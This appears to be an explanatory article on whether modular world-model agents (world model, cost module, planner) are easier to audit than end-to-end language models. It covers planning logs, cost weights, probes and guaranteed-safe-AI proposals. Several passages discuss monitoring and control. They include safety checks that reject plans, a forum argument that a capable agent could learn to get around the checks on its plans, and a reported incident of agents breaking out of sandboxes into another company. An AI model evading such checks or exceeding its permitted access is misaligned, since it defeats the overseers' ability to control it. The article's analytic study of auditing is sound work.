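# Are AI systems built from a world model, a cost module and a planner easier to audit than end-to-end models?

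## What is being compared, and what does auditing an AI system involve?

A world-model agent is an AI system that chooses its actions using three parts. One forecasts what each possible action would lead to, another scores the forecasts, and a third searches for the action with the best score. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. In the newer systems, neural networks learn the forecasting part from data. The best-known advocate of such systems is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He proposes them as an alternative to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and expects them to be safer and easier to control.

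### Language models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats these steps, often millions of times.

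A large language model is a network of this kind for text. It takes in a sequence of words or word fragments and outputs a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes the program as then picking the most probable word, though in practice it often draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds the word to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the model to predict existing text and then train it further on good answers and completed tasks. An agent built on a language model runs the same loop, except that some of the text it produces is commands to other software. The agent is therefore an end-to-end model, a single network trained as a whole from input to output, with no part assigned to prediction, scoring or planning. Any planning the model does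 happens somewhere in the same weights as everything else.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun's alternative, set out in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), divides an agent into six modules, which exchange information as follows.

| Module | Receives | Passes on | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor signals | An estimate of the current state of the world | Training |
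| World model | The current state and a proposed series of actions | Predicted future states | Training |
| Cost module | A current or predicted state | One number, where lower is better | A fixed part from the designers (the intrinsic cost) and a trained part (the critic) |
| Planner (LeCun's "actor") | The state estimate and the predicted costs | Proposed actions to the world model, the chosen action to the motors | A search procedure from the designers, plus an optional trained shortcut |
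| Short-term memory | States and their costs | The same records, to the world model and the critic | Mostly the designers' choice of storage |
| Configurator | Input from all the other modules | Settings that adapt the other modules to the task | Training, by a method still to be worked out |

When a warehouse robot has to reach a shelf, for example, its perception module turns the camera image x into a state estimate, s₀ = Enc(x). The planner proposes a series of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The world model predicts the state after each action, using each prediction as the starting point for the next: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ). The cost module scores every predicted state, and the sum C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … is the predicted cost of the whole plan. The planner then changes the actions to reduce this sum. It can use gradients because every module is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate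 how a small change in an action would change the cost. Where the cost jumps abruptly, the planner can use tree search or another method instead. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, then takes a new image and repeats the process.

Planning this way is slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with. LeCun therefore adds a policy network that maps the state estimate to an action without using the world model or the cost module. Engineers would train it to copy the planner's results, much as a driver's deliberate movements become habit. When the policy network chooses the action, the agent works much like an end-to-end model, taking in an image and producing an action.

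In this design, people write only the intrinsic cost, the search procedure, the connections between modules and the training objectives by hand. Gradient descent trains the perception module, world model, critic and policy network. The configurator would also be trained, though Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train it among the open problems. Dawid and LeCun call the cost function "known", while the 2022 paper lists it, with the world model, among the things the agent learns. Each description is partly right, because the intrinsic cost is fixed and the critic is trained.

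Even the fixed part of the cost module depends on training for its input. A designer can write a rule that penalises contact with people, but a trained network has to supply the number that represents contact. The comparison is therefore between two ways of arranging trained networks. LeCun's design gives each network a named job and a boundary where an auditor can record its inputs and outputs. An auditor can also record what goes in and out of a language model's layers, but nobody has assigned those layers separate jobs.

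### What passes between the modules

An interface is what one module passes to the next. Some interfaces are human-readable. For example, a driving system might pass on a list such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving left". In LeCun's design the interfaces are mostly latent representations, which are lists of numbers a network uses internally to stand for an observation or a state. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers. The fortieth number may rise as a box gets closer, or it may follow some mixture of distance, lighting and colour that no word describes.

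In the paper, LeCun suggests giving the representation a little more structure by using a memory with a separate entry for each thing in the world. Moving a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room would then change only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms. An auditor could see which entries had changed, although each entry would still be a list of learned numbers.

A world model that predicted the next video frame would be easier to audit, because anyone could look at the frame. LeCun argues against predicting frames because so much of each one is unpredictable. No model can forecast the ripples on a pond or the movement of leaves in the wind for long, and a robot seldom needs to know about them. Dawid and LeCun explain that the method used for text does not work for video. A language model can give a probability to each word in its vocabulary because the list is finite and fairly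 short. A colour image of only 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 separate values, and no program could list a probability for every image they might form. A network trained to make a single guess instead tends to produce the average of all the plausible futures, which is a blur.

LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network trained to predict latent representations instead of pixels or words. One encoder turns the present observation x into a representation. A second encoder does the same for y, the observation that followed. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real thing:

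error = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z))

The extra input z represents what can't be predicted from the present. In LeCun's example, a car is approaching a fork in the road, and z is 0 if it goes left and 1 if it goes right. The encoders can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the trees along the road.

Left like this, the training has a useless solution. If both encoders give the same constant output for every image, the prediction is always perfect and the representation contains nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the representations varied. LeWorldModel, a small recent JEPA system, shows how short the full recipe can be. As *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) sets it out, training minimises

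‖Pred(Enc(oₖ), aₖ) − Enc(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(Enc)

where oₖ is the observation at step k, aₖ is the action in encoded form, R is the penalty against collapse and λ is its weight.

Neither term rewards numbers that a person can interpret. LeCun accepts that a JEPA gives up the ability to generate outputs, so there is no picture to check either. He also notes that the design of the encoders and predictor implicitly determines which details are kept. Nobody lists what to leave out, so an important detail could be discarded just as the leaves are. He proposes adding outputs trained on quantities that the designers already know to be important, which helps with dangers that somebody has anticipated.

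### Where the design stands in late 2026

Nobody has yet published a working version of all six modules. Existing research systems combine an encoder, a predictor and a search procedure.

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC is the best-known of the larger systems of this kind. Its developers trained a JEPA on video and then on a modest amount of robot data. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), it could then plan manipulation tasks without further training for them. Planning takes time because the system has to search through action sequences at every step. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes for a comparable planner that generates pixels.

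LeWorldModel is much smaller, and researchers train its encoder and predictor together from scratch. Its planner compares the predicted representation with that of a goal and searches for actions that bring the two closer. This cost module is much simpler than the one LeCun described. The designer supplies only a distance formula and a goal, so there are no written rules, such as one about collisions, for an auditor to read.

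New variants appear about every month. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) changes LeWorldModel's training so that the first numbers in the representation carry most of the information needed for prediction. The modified version reached its goals more often than the original, with less planning capacity on average. In *LeWAM* (2026), a world model and a policy share one encoder and train together, and the resulting model can either act directly or plan. The paper calls this system end-to-end, meaning that its parts are trained together. The parts still have separate roles but fewer weights of their own. French Tech Journal (2026) also reports the launch of RoboJEPA, a project to scale up world models across different kinds of robot.

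The main commercial effort is AMI Labs, LeCun's company in Paris. Fortune (2026) reports that it launched in March 2026, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports funding of $1.03 billion. In its statement of aims, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". The intended uses include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. The systems are meant to plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", but the statement does not explain how the guardrails would work. As of September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) found the leading world-model companies, including AMI, unwilling to talk about products. An outside auditor can therefore examine papers and research code, but not a deployed system.

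The term "world model" also covers other kinds of model. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes LeCun's definition of a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), by contrast, generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. People can look at what Atlas produces, so evidence about how readable it is does not apply to a JEPA.

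### Four auditing tasks

Auditability is how well an outsider can do four different things: read a system's state, explain its actions, locate its faults and confirm that a correction worked. Suppose the warehouse robot drives into a closed glass door.

The auditor will want to know whether the state estimate included a door, and whether the world model predicted a collision or a clear way through. Reading the state means recovering facts like these from the system's internal numbers. A single correct reading could be luck, so the auditor's method has to agree with independent measurements across many scenes, including some that look different from those used to develop the method.

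Explaining the action means saying why the robot went straight on when it could have taken a detour. If an explanation is good, changing the supposed cause also changes the action. A planner helps here because its log might show the predicted cost of each route, such as 4.1 for going straight and 6.3 for the detour. If the auditor raises the first number to 7, the robot takes the detour. This confirms that the robot chose the route with the lower predicted cost, but it doesn't explain why driving at a glass door scored 4.1.

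When a robot hits a glass door, an auditor has to find which component failed. The encoder may have dropped the glass as an irrelevant detail. Or the door may have been in the state estimate, and the world model may have predicted that the robot would pass through it. The cost module may have put too small a penalty on collisions, or the planner may have stopped searching before it found a route with a lower penalty. The accident looks the same from the outside in every case, but each fault needs a different repair.

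The last job is correction, which includes confirming that the fix worked. The engineers need evidence that the robot now stops at this door and at other glass doors, and that it has not started to stop at open doorways. If the fault was a penalty in the intrinsic cost, the change may take one line. If it was in the encoder, the engineers have to retrain a network whose output every other module relies on. They also have to retest the other modules, because the world model and the critic learned from the old encoder's output, and retraining can change what that output represents.

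A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a controller is just a table with one action for each of ten million situations, an auditor can find the faulty entry, change it and prove that no other entry changed, but the table contains no reasons for its actions. If a car passes a readable list of nearby objects to a neural network that decides when to brake, an auditor can check what the car detected, but the reason it braked late is hard to find in the network's weights. The robot with the planner keeps an exact record of its choice, although nobody can read its state. A language model can readily produce reasons in plain English, but the auditor then has to find out whether those reasons produced the action.

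## Why might separate modules be easier to inspect and correct?

When an agent has a planner, the auditor at least knows the rule by which it chooses, because the designers wrote that rule. The argument for separate modules builds on this, and at its strongest it has four premises:

1. The planner chooses actions using only the predicted outcomes and their scores.
2. Engineers can record all the predictions and scores.
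3. A person or a separate program can stop a bad plan before the robot carries it out.
4. Engineers can change a bad goal without retraining the world model.

If these premises are true, an auditor can look up why the robot acted as it did without having to trust the system's own account of itself, and engineers can sometimes fix a bad choice by editing a formula. The premises combine claims from several people. LeCun's claims are mostly about control, while the claim that modules make a system easier to inspect comes from a reader of his 2022 paper.

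### The planning loop and its records

In that paper, LeCun divides planning into seven steps, from encoding the sensor signals to storing the results in memory. He leaves the search method open. One common choice is the cross-entropy method, which finds good plans by repeated sampling and needs no gradients. For a robot carrying a cup of coffee across a room, it works like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a state estimate.
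2. The planner draws, say, 300 random action sequences, each five actions long. It draws them from a bell curve with a certain mean and spread.
3. The world model predicts the five states that would follow from each sequence.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores for each sequence.
5. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest totals and discards the rest.
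6. It calculates the mean and spread of those 30, draws 300 new sequences from the new bell curve, and has them predicted and scored in the same way. After perhaps ten rounds the sequences are nearly identical.
7. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

An example with one number shows how sampling narrows the search for a plan. Suppose the robot only has to choose how many metres to the left of the straight path to walk. The planner tries −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, and the predicted costs are 9, 7, 5, 4 and 6. It keeps the two values with the lowest costs, 0.4 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so about two thirds of the next samples will fall between 0.4 and 0.9.

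With 300 sequences and ten rounds, the planner compares 3,000 plans and the world model predicts 15,000 states before the robot makes one move. A program can record:

- the state estimate at the start
- every candidate plan, with its predicted states and the separate terms of its cost
- the mean and spread after each round
- the random seed, a number that lets a computer repeat the same "random" draws
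- the action the robot took, and the state estimate that followed it

LeCun's memory module would store some of this anyway, including the costs of states that the world model only predicted. An auditor would also want the rejected plans and the separate cost terms.

With the seed and a saved copy of the modules, the auditor can rerun a decision and change one thing at a time. The auditor can also measure how far each prediction was from the state estimate that followed, without knowing what any of the numbers mean. A sudden rise in this error suggests that the robot has met something the world model can't predict. But the prediction and the later state estimate both depend on the same encoder, so if the encoder leaves out a glass door, the error can stay small until the robot hits the glass.

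A language model that writes one answer leaves no comparable list of scored alternatives. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that there is "no search in a pure LLM". He added that in some newer systems, a language model writes many candidate answers and a separate network rates them. Those systems could keep a similar log, so this advantage comes from explicitly searching and scoring alternatives, which an agent can do without a JEPA.

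The planner's log is also incomplete in two situations. The first is when the fast policy network chooses the action. The system still stores the state and its cost, and may predict the next state, but it compares no alternatives. The second is when the policy network gives the planner its first guess, as LeCun suggests. In the cross-entropy method, that guess would set the centre of the first bell curve. The planner would still choose by predicted cost, but a trained network would have influenced which plans it considered. If the planner never sampled the safest route, the log would contain no score for that route and no record of why it was missing.

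### Correcting the robot with the cup

Suppose the robot has two ways to cross the room. Plan A passes close behind a person, and plan B goes around a table. The cost of a plan is

cost = time + spill + w × closeness

where "spill" is a score for the risk of spilling the coffee, "closeness" is a score that rises as the robot gets nearer to a person, and w is the weight that the designers give to closeness.

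| Plan | Time | Spill | Closeness | Total when w = 0.2 | Total when w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, behind the person | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4.2 | 9 |
| B, around the table | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 6 |

The designers set w to 0.2, and the robot brushes past the person. The auditor opens the log and sees that plan A has a closeness score of 6, so the world model did predict a close pass. Plan A won because the weight on closeness was so low. The auditor raises w to 1 and reruns the decision, and this time the robot goes around the table. The auditor read six scores and one weight, and changed only the weight, so every prediction stayed the same.

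The auditor can also work out how large the change has to be. Plan A's total is 3 + 6w and plan B's is 5 + w, so the detour has the lower total when w is above 0.4. But w can also be too high. Suppose plan C is to wait until the person leaves, with scores of 10, 0 and 0. Its total is always 10, so once w is above 5, waiting has a lower total than the detour and the robot stands still whenever somebody is in the way. The auditor can find this problem from the log without moving the robot.

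Suppose that the encoder missed the person, and plan A's closeness score was 1. Plan A's total cost would be 3 + w and plan B's would be 5 + w, so plan A would win at every value of w, and no change to the goal could fix this. The auditor could still compare the low closeness score in the log with the camera image and see that the fault came before the cost module. This works only because the example has a score called "closeness" that tracks distance. In a real system that score comes from latent representations, and whether people can read those is a separate question.

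### Changing the goal in LeCun's design

LeCun's cost module has the same general form as the cup formula. For a state s,

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

Each IC is a fixed term in the intrinsic cost, each TC is a trained term in the critic, and the u's and v's are weights. The weight on closeness, w, would be one of the u's. But in LeCun's design, the configurator sets these weights and adjusts them for each task. Because the configurator is a trained network, w might not be a number in a settings file. To make the correction last, engineers would have to override the configurator or limit the values it can choose.

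LeCun wants the cost module's fixed terms closed to learning and to "external modifications", so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. This protects the safety rules from the agent and from tampering, but engineers also need a way to replace a bad rule. The paper doesn't describe one. The simplest would be to issue a new version of the cost module, much as manufacturers update the software in a car.

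Even then, changing the intrinsic cost affects trained parts other than the world model. The critic learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost, so after the change it would keep predicting the old values. The policy network has the same problem, because it learned to copy plans that were best under the old costs. Engineers would have to retrain both or switch them off. Retraining the critic may be fairly easy, since a program can score the stored states again with the new formula and train the critic on the results, without the robot having to repeat its experiences.

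The best evidence that engineers can change a goal without changing the world model comes from V-JEPA 2-AC. According to the abstract of its paper, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects using an image of the desired result as the goal. The developers had collected no data from those robots and provided no reward for the tasks. Engineers can give such a robot a new goal by changing the image and keeping the same world model. Adding a penalty for closeness to people is a different kind of change, and it would work only if the representation included information about where people are.

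### Stopping a plan before the robot acts

Dawid and LeCun point out that an agent of this kind can predict the cost of an action without taking it. That leaves time for a safety check between choosing a plan and carrying it out. The check could be part of the cost or a separate program that rejects plans.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) puts the check in the cost by adding "guardrail" terms to the objective and applying them to every predicted state in the plan. But when the terms are added together, a lower score on another term can outweigh a guardrail. Suppose w is 1 and somebody moves the table, so that plan B's time score rises from 4 to 8. Plan B's total cost is now 10 and plan A's is 9, so the robot chooses plan A and brushes past the person again. A separate program that rejected every plan with a closeness score above 5 would block plan A however long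 the detour was. That program would need a safe fallback, such as stopping, for when it rejects every plan.

The result also depends on how the planner treats uncertainty, which an auditor who looked only at the weights would miss. LeCun's world model can predict several futures for the same plan, and he says the planner can minimise either the average cost or the worst. Suppose the weight is the original 0.2 and, in one out of ten futures, the person steps back into the robot, raising plan A's spill score from 1 to 9. Plan A's average cost is then 5.0, still less than plan B's 5.2. Its worst-case cost is 12.2, so a planner that minimises the worst case chooses plan B.

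The check runs again each time the robot replans, so the system has several chances to detect a danger five actions away. Dangers further ahead than the planner predicts show up only in the critic's estimate, which is a single number with no accompanying predicted states.

All of this depends on the world model's predictions being right, and searching over many plans makes its errors more likely to matter. When the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost out of 3,000, it tends to favour plans whose predicted cost is low because the world model is wrong about them. LeCun's lecture lists planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, which includes preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. In the interview with Manyika, he said future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. A safety check could then reject plans whose predicted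 outcomes are unreliable, as well as plans with a high predicted cost.

### LeCun's safety claims

In the Harvard lecture, LeCun said that AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He used almost the same words in Paris in February 2025, in a talk that Language Log transcribed, and added that developers of language models rely on fine-tuning, which is further training on good answers. They have to hope that the behaviour carries over to situations the examples didn't include. In LeCun's design, a developer who wants a robot to avoid people adds a term to the objective, and the planner applies it to every plan.

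This is a claim about control. A system can obey a rule even if nobody can interpret its predictions, and LeCun does not promise that people will be able to interpret them. In the 2026 interview, he said that models that learn to predict scientific data are "not necessarily models that explain anything".

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports a post in which LeCun proposed many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. As in the cup example, a designer could write the knife rule as a short formula, though its inputs would again come from trained networks. LeCun's list also includes empathy and subservience to humans, and it's much harder to see what formula would express those. Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine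 Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the intrinsic cost leaves a hard technical problem unsolved.

LeCun's case against fine-tuning rests partly on a calculation. If a language model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, and an answer is n words long, then the probability that the whole answer is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 in 100, the formula gives a 37% chance of a correct answer after 100 words and almost none after 1,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix such models without a major redesign. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one wrong word ruins the answer. Neither assumption fits a model that notices and corrects its mistakes. The same objection would also apply to LeCun's own design, because its world model bases each prediction on the previous one. That system can limit the build-up of errors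 by taking a new image after every action, just as a language model can by checking and correcting its work.

LeCun ends the lecture by claiming that guardrails can make systems "safe by construction". On one of the last slides, he proposes solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people intend, by trial and error and testing in sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that keeps a system from doing damage outside it. He evidently expects designers to get some guardrails wrong at first and to find the mistakes by testing.

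In October 2026, Yann LeCun blamed bad sandboxes for a series of incidents with language-model agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A bad sandbox would be a problem for a modular agent too, so the incidents are weak evidence for either design over the other.

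### Does planning make a system "much easier" to interpret?

The claim about inspection comes from Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), posted on the forum LessWrong soon after LeCun's paper appeared. Vendrov wrote that interpretability "becomes much easier" because the agent plans explicitly, with a world model that only makes predictions, so people could see what the agent was about to do and check its plan for catastrophic states before letting it act.

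Vendrov attached two conditions. People have to be able to understand the world model's hidden states, which he thought they could do by tracing how small groups of artificial neurons work together. The modules also have to stay distinct. He warned that training might lead the world model or the configurator to make its own decisions, which would undermine the explanation in the planner's log.

The commenters disagreed about how much the modules would help. One replied that the system was still "a big old pile of vectors", with a cost function added. The commenter argued that if those vectors matched concepts that people use, the same would be true of any other neural network. Another thought that LeCun's design looked extraordinarily hard to interpret, perhaps impossible, but that other designs would be even worse.

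Another commenter was unsure how much dividing a model into parts helps. If engineers train the parts separately, people can reason about each one from what it was trained to do. But a part might learn to pursue its own goal, which would make its label misleading. Someone else was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain just a world model, because its structure and training can suit that one job. Nobody in the thread had experimental evidence to settle the question, because the full system didn't exist.

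In his replies, Vendrov narrowed his claim to a comparison between LeCun's agent and one trained by trial and error to turn observations directly into actions. He wrote that the world model's state might still be hard to decode, but that this would be much easier than working out what the other agent was trying to do from its network's activity. This is plausible because the planner at least shows which predicted states LeCun's agent preferred. It doesn't follow that LeCun's agent is easier to interpret than a present-day language model, which often writes out its reasoning. Vendrov also said that the comparison holds only if the boundary between the world model and the planner survives training, which he called "an assumption LeCun makes but doesn't defend".

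In the same post he argued that nobody would know in advance whether the whole agent was safe. Most of its intelligence would go into prediction, its built-in goals would be simple, and its behaviour would result from the interaction between the two. He compared this to self-driving cars, where engineers can understand and debug each component but still need enormous amounts of testing to learn how the components behave together on the road. He expected such testing to become more expensive as systems became more capable, and thought a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to get around the checks on its plans.

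### Guaranteed safe AI

A separate proposal asks for much more than a log and a set of modules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, similar to what regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear power plants. The guarantee needs three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
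- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

For the robot with the cup, the specification might require the chance of touching a person while carrying hot coffee to stay below one in a million per trip. The verifier would have to show that the robot meets this limit in every situation that the world model covers. A planner only compares a few thousand plans for the present situation and picks the one that the cost module scores best, which doesn't prove that the robot would meet the limit in other situations.

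Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the system's code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
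| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

A trained JEPA belongs at level 1 because, although it is a separate module, its content comes from training and nobody has checked it. Moving it to level 3 would mean replacing it with, or translating it into, something that experts could go through piece by piece. An auditor can locate the predictions in a separate world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to establish that the predictions are right.

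Their world model also has to describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification, and cover every future effect relevant to that specification. Where exact prediction isn't possible, it should err on the side of caution, whereas a JEPA may leave the detail out. For example, nobody can write an accurate and readable model of everything a person might do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them. The model of the room would allow for any step the person could take in the next second, instead of predicting one, and the robot would have to keep clear of them all.

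The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%, which is far too low for handling hot coffee near people. They respond to critics who say the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

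Engineers have written adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. Homes and hospitals are much harder to model. Modules help with the proofs because a verifier can sometimes divide a large proof into smaller ones about separate components. But many trained components have no precise specification that a verifier could prove they meet. It may be possible to define safe driving for a whole car even when nobody can define correctness for its object detector.

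Under the proposal, the verifier can use a world model that is entirely separate from the AI system it checks, so the system itself doesn't have to be modular or readable. The paper's examples include a large language model that translates computer code and a household robot run by a model trained on images and text. Both could be end-to-end models. A company could therefore build a readable world model to check a language model. It could also build a modular robot whose world model nobody can read.

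## Can people read what a learned world model predicts?

To use a planner's log, an auditor has to be able to interpret the predicted states in it. If the robot with the coffee cup passes too close to somebody, the auditor needs to know where the world model expected that person to be. Anyone can see this in the output of a world model that generates pictures, but a JEPA predicts vectors, so the auditor needs another way to work out the person's predicted position.

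### Predictions that people can watch

Generating pictures makes planning much slower. The planning times given earlier come from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the paper that introduced V-JEPA 2-AC. The paper compared that system with a planner built on a version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, that had been trained further on robot recordings. Both planners used the cross-entropy method with ten rounds of sampling, planned one action ahead and ran on the same type of graphics card.

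| | Cosmos (generates video) | V-JEPA 2-AC (predicts representations) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions per round | 80 | 800 |
| Planning time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Success at reaching a point | 80% | 100% |
| Success at grasping a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Success at grasping a box | 20% | 20% |
| Success at moving a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Success at moving a box | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC made one prediction every 2 milliseconds and Cosmos made one every 300 milliseconds, so Cosmos's predictions, which people can watch, took about 150 times as long. At Cosmos's speed, picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere takes more than an hour. The success rates come from only ten attempts at each skill, and Cosmos might have done better with as many samples as V-JEPA 2-AC.

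A company could save time by planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and using Cosmos to generate a video of only the chosen plan, but the video would come from a different model with its own errors. If the video showed the robot passing at a safe distance, the auditor still wouldn't know what V-JEPA 2-AC had predicted.

Generated videos also contain mistakes. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* lists objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that drift, and identical actions that have different results at different times. A person can spot these faults by watching, but a program that enforces a rule about how close objects may get would need a trained network to estimate distances from the frames. The survey found that only 6 of 163 systems let a program look up the state of individual objects, or physical quantities, while the model is running.

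DreamerV3 learns to play games and control simulated robots. It predicts latent representations, but it also has a decoder, a network that turns each representation into an image. As *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains, the agent learns its behaviour from the representations and doesn't need the images. An auditor can still decode the representations to see roughly what the model predicted.

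Engineers can also add a decoder to a trained JEPA. They run the encoder on many images and train the decoder to reproduce each image from its representation. But the decoder has to fill in every pixel, including parts of the scene that the representation leaves out, and training pushes it towards the most likely guess for those parts.

Suppose the warehouse robot's encoder discards information about glass doors, and most corridors in the decoder's training images end in one. The decoder will tend to draw a glass door at the end of any corridor. After the crash, the auditor would see a door in the decoded picture, conclude that the robot had detected it, and look for the fault in the cost module instead of the encoder. Liu (2026) similarly warns in *Probing the Latent World* that when a language model is attached to describe what an encoder has represented, the description can be fluent and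 accurate because of what the language model had already learned.

An auditor can check the decoder by photographing the corridor with and without the door and decoding both representations. If both decoded images show a door, the decoder is adding it. This test only catches false details that somebody thinks to look for.

Auditors can also test a JEPA's predictions without decoding them. The V-JEPA 2 developers took a case where they knew the correct arm movement and plotted the predicted cost of a grid of other movements. The movement with the lowest cost was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one. An auditor can tell from such a plot that the model predicts the effects of arm movements roughly correctly, but not what else it predicts will happen in the scene.

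### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to read a known quantity out of a network's internal activity. To build one for the distance to the nearest person, an auditor needs several thousand images with measured distances. The auditor runs the encoder on each image, leaving its weights alone, and records the representation h. A program then finds the weights w and the constant b that make this formula fit best:

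distance ≈ w · h + b

The dot means the program multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results. The auditor then tries the formula on images the program hasn't used. A common score is R², the share of the variation in distance that the formula accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average distance.

This is a linear probe. A probe with several layers can find information stored in a more complicated form, but it might also be computing the distance itself. A high score from such a probe is therefore weaker evidence of how the network organises information.

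Even a perfect linear probe may read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in a robot's representation, h₇ and h₄₀, both rise as a person gets closer. The probe relies on h₇, while the world model's predictor uses only h₄₀. In clear weather, both numbers track the person's distance. In fog, h₄₀ stops responding and the robot drives on as if the way were clear, while the probe still gives the correct distance. The auditor could discover that the predictor doesn't use h₇ by changing h₇ and rerunning the planner, which would choose the same route as before.

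*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found this kind of gap in language models. A probe estimated how decisive an agent was about its next action, with a correlation of 0.77. Editing the activity at the same place produced a chosen action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits of the same size. The model might still use that information in a way the edits didn't affect.

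### What probes found inside V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for physical quantities in three sizes of V-JEPA 2. For comparison, they tested VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in the missing pixels of partly hidden videos. They examined only the encoders, which process a video through a series of layers, and trained a separate set of probes on each layer's output.

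One task was to tell possible events from impossible ones. The videos came in matched pairs, and in the impossible version an object might vanish, change from a cube into a cone, or suddenly reverse its path. For the other task, the researchers generated videos of a single ball rolling across a floor, so they knew its exact motion in each one. The ball moved at constant velocity in 392 videos, which covered eight directions and seven speeds, and accelerated steadily in another 280.

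In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes told possible from impossible events with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions didn't reliably show one. Probes for counting objects and for recognising what was in an image improved without a jump at that depth, so the jump doesn't simply mark where everything becomes readable.

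A JEPA's predictor normally works from the encoder's final output, but when Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on each layer in turn, those using the middle layers were best at detecting implausible events. An auditor who probes a middle layer may therefore find a fact that is much harder to recover from the representation the planner uses.

The ball's speed was readable from the early layers, but its direction of motion became readable only at the jump. To find out how widely the encoder spreads information about direction, the researchers trained a probe, removed what it had read, and trained another on the rest. If q is the probe's direction in the representation, scaled to length 1, the removal step is

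new h = h − (h · q)q

They repeated this until new probes did little better than chance. Direction of motion took about 40 to 50 independent features at the jump and up to 80 near the output, while the difference between possible and impossible events took about 20.

The probes for direction and those for plausibility shared few features, though they should share many if the encoder used its record of direction to judge whether an event was possible. The average angle between the two sets was 69° to 75° in most of the layers where both were readable, and 90° would mean no overlap. The features for direction accounted for 7% to 13% of those for plausibility, which is about what chance would produce, since direction took up 66 to 136 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions (6% to 13%).

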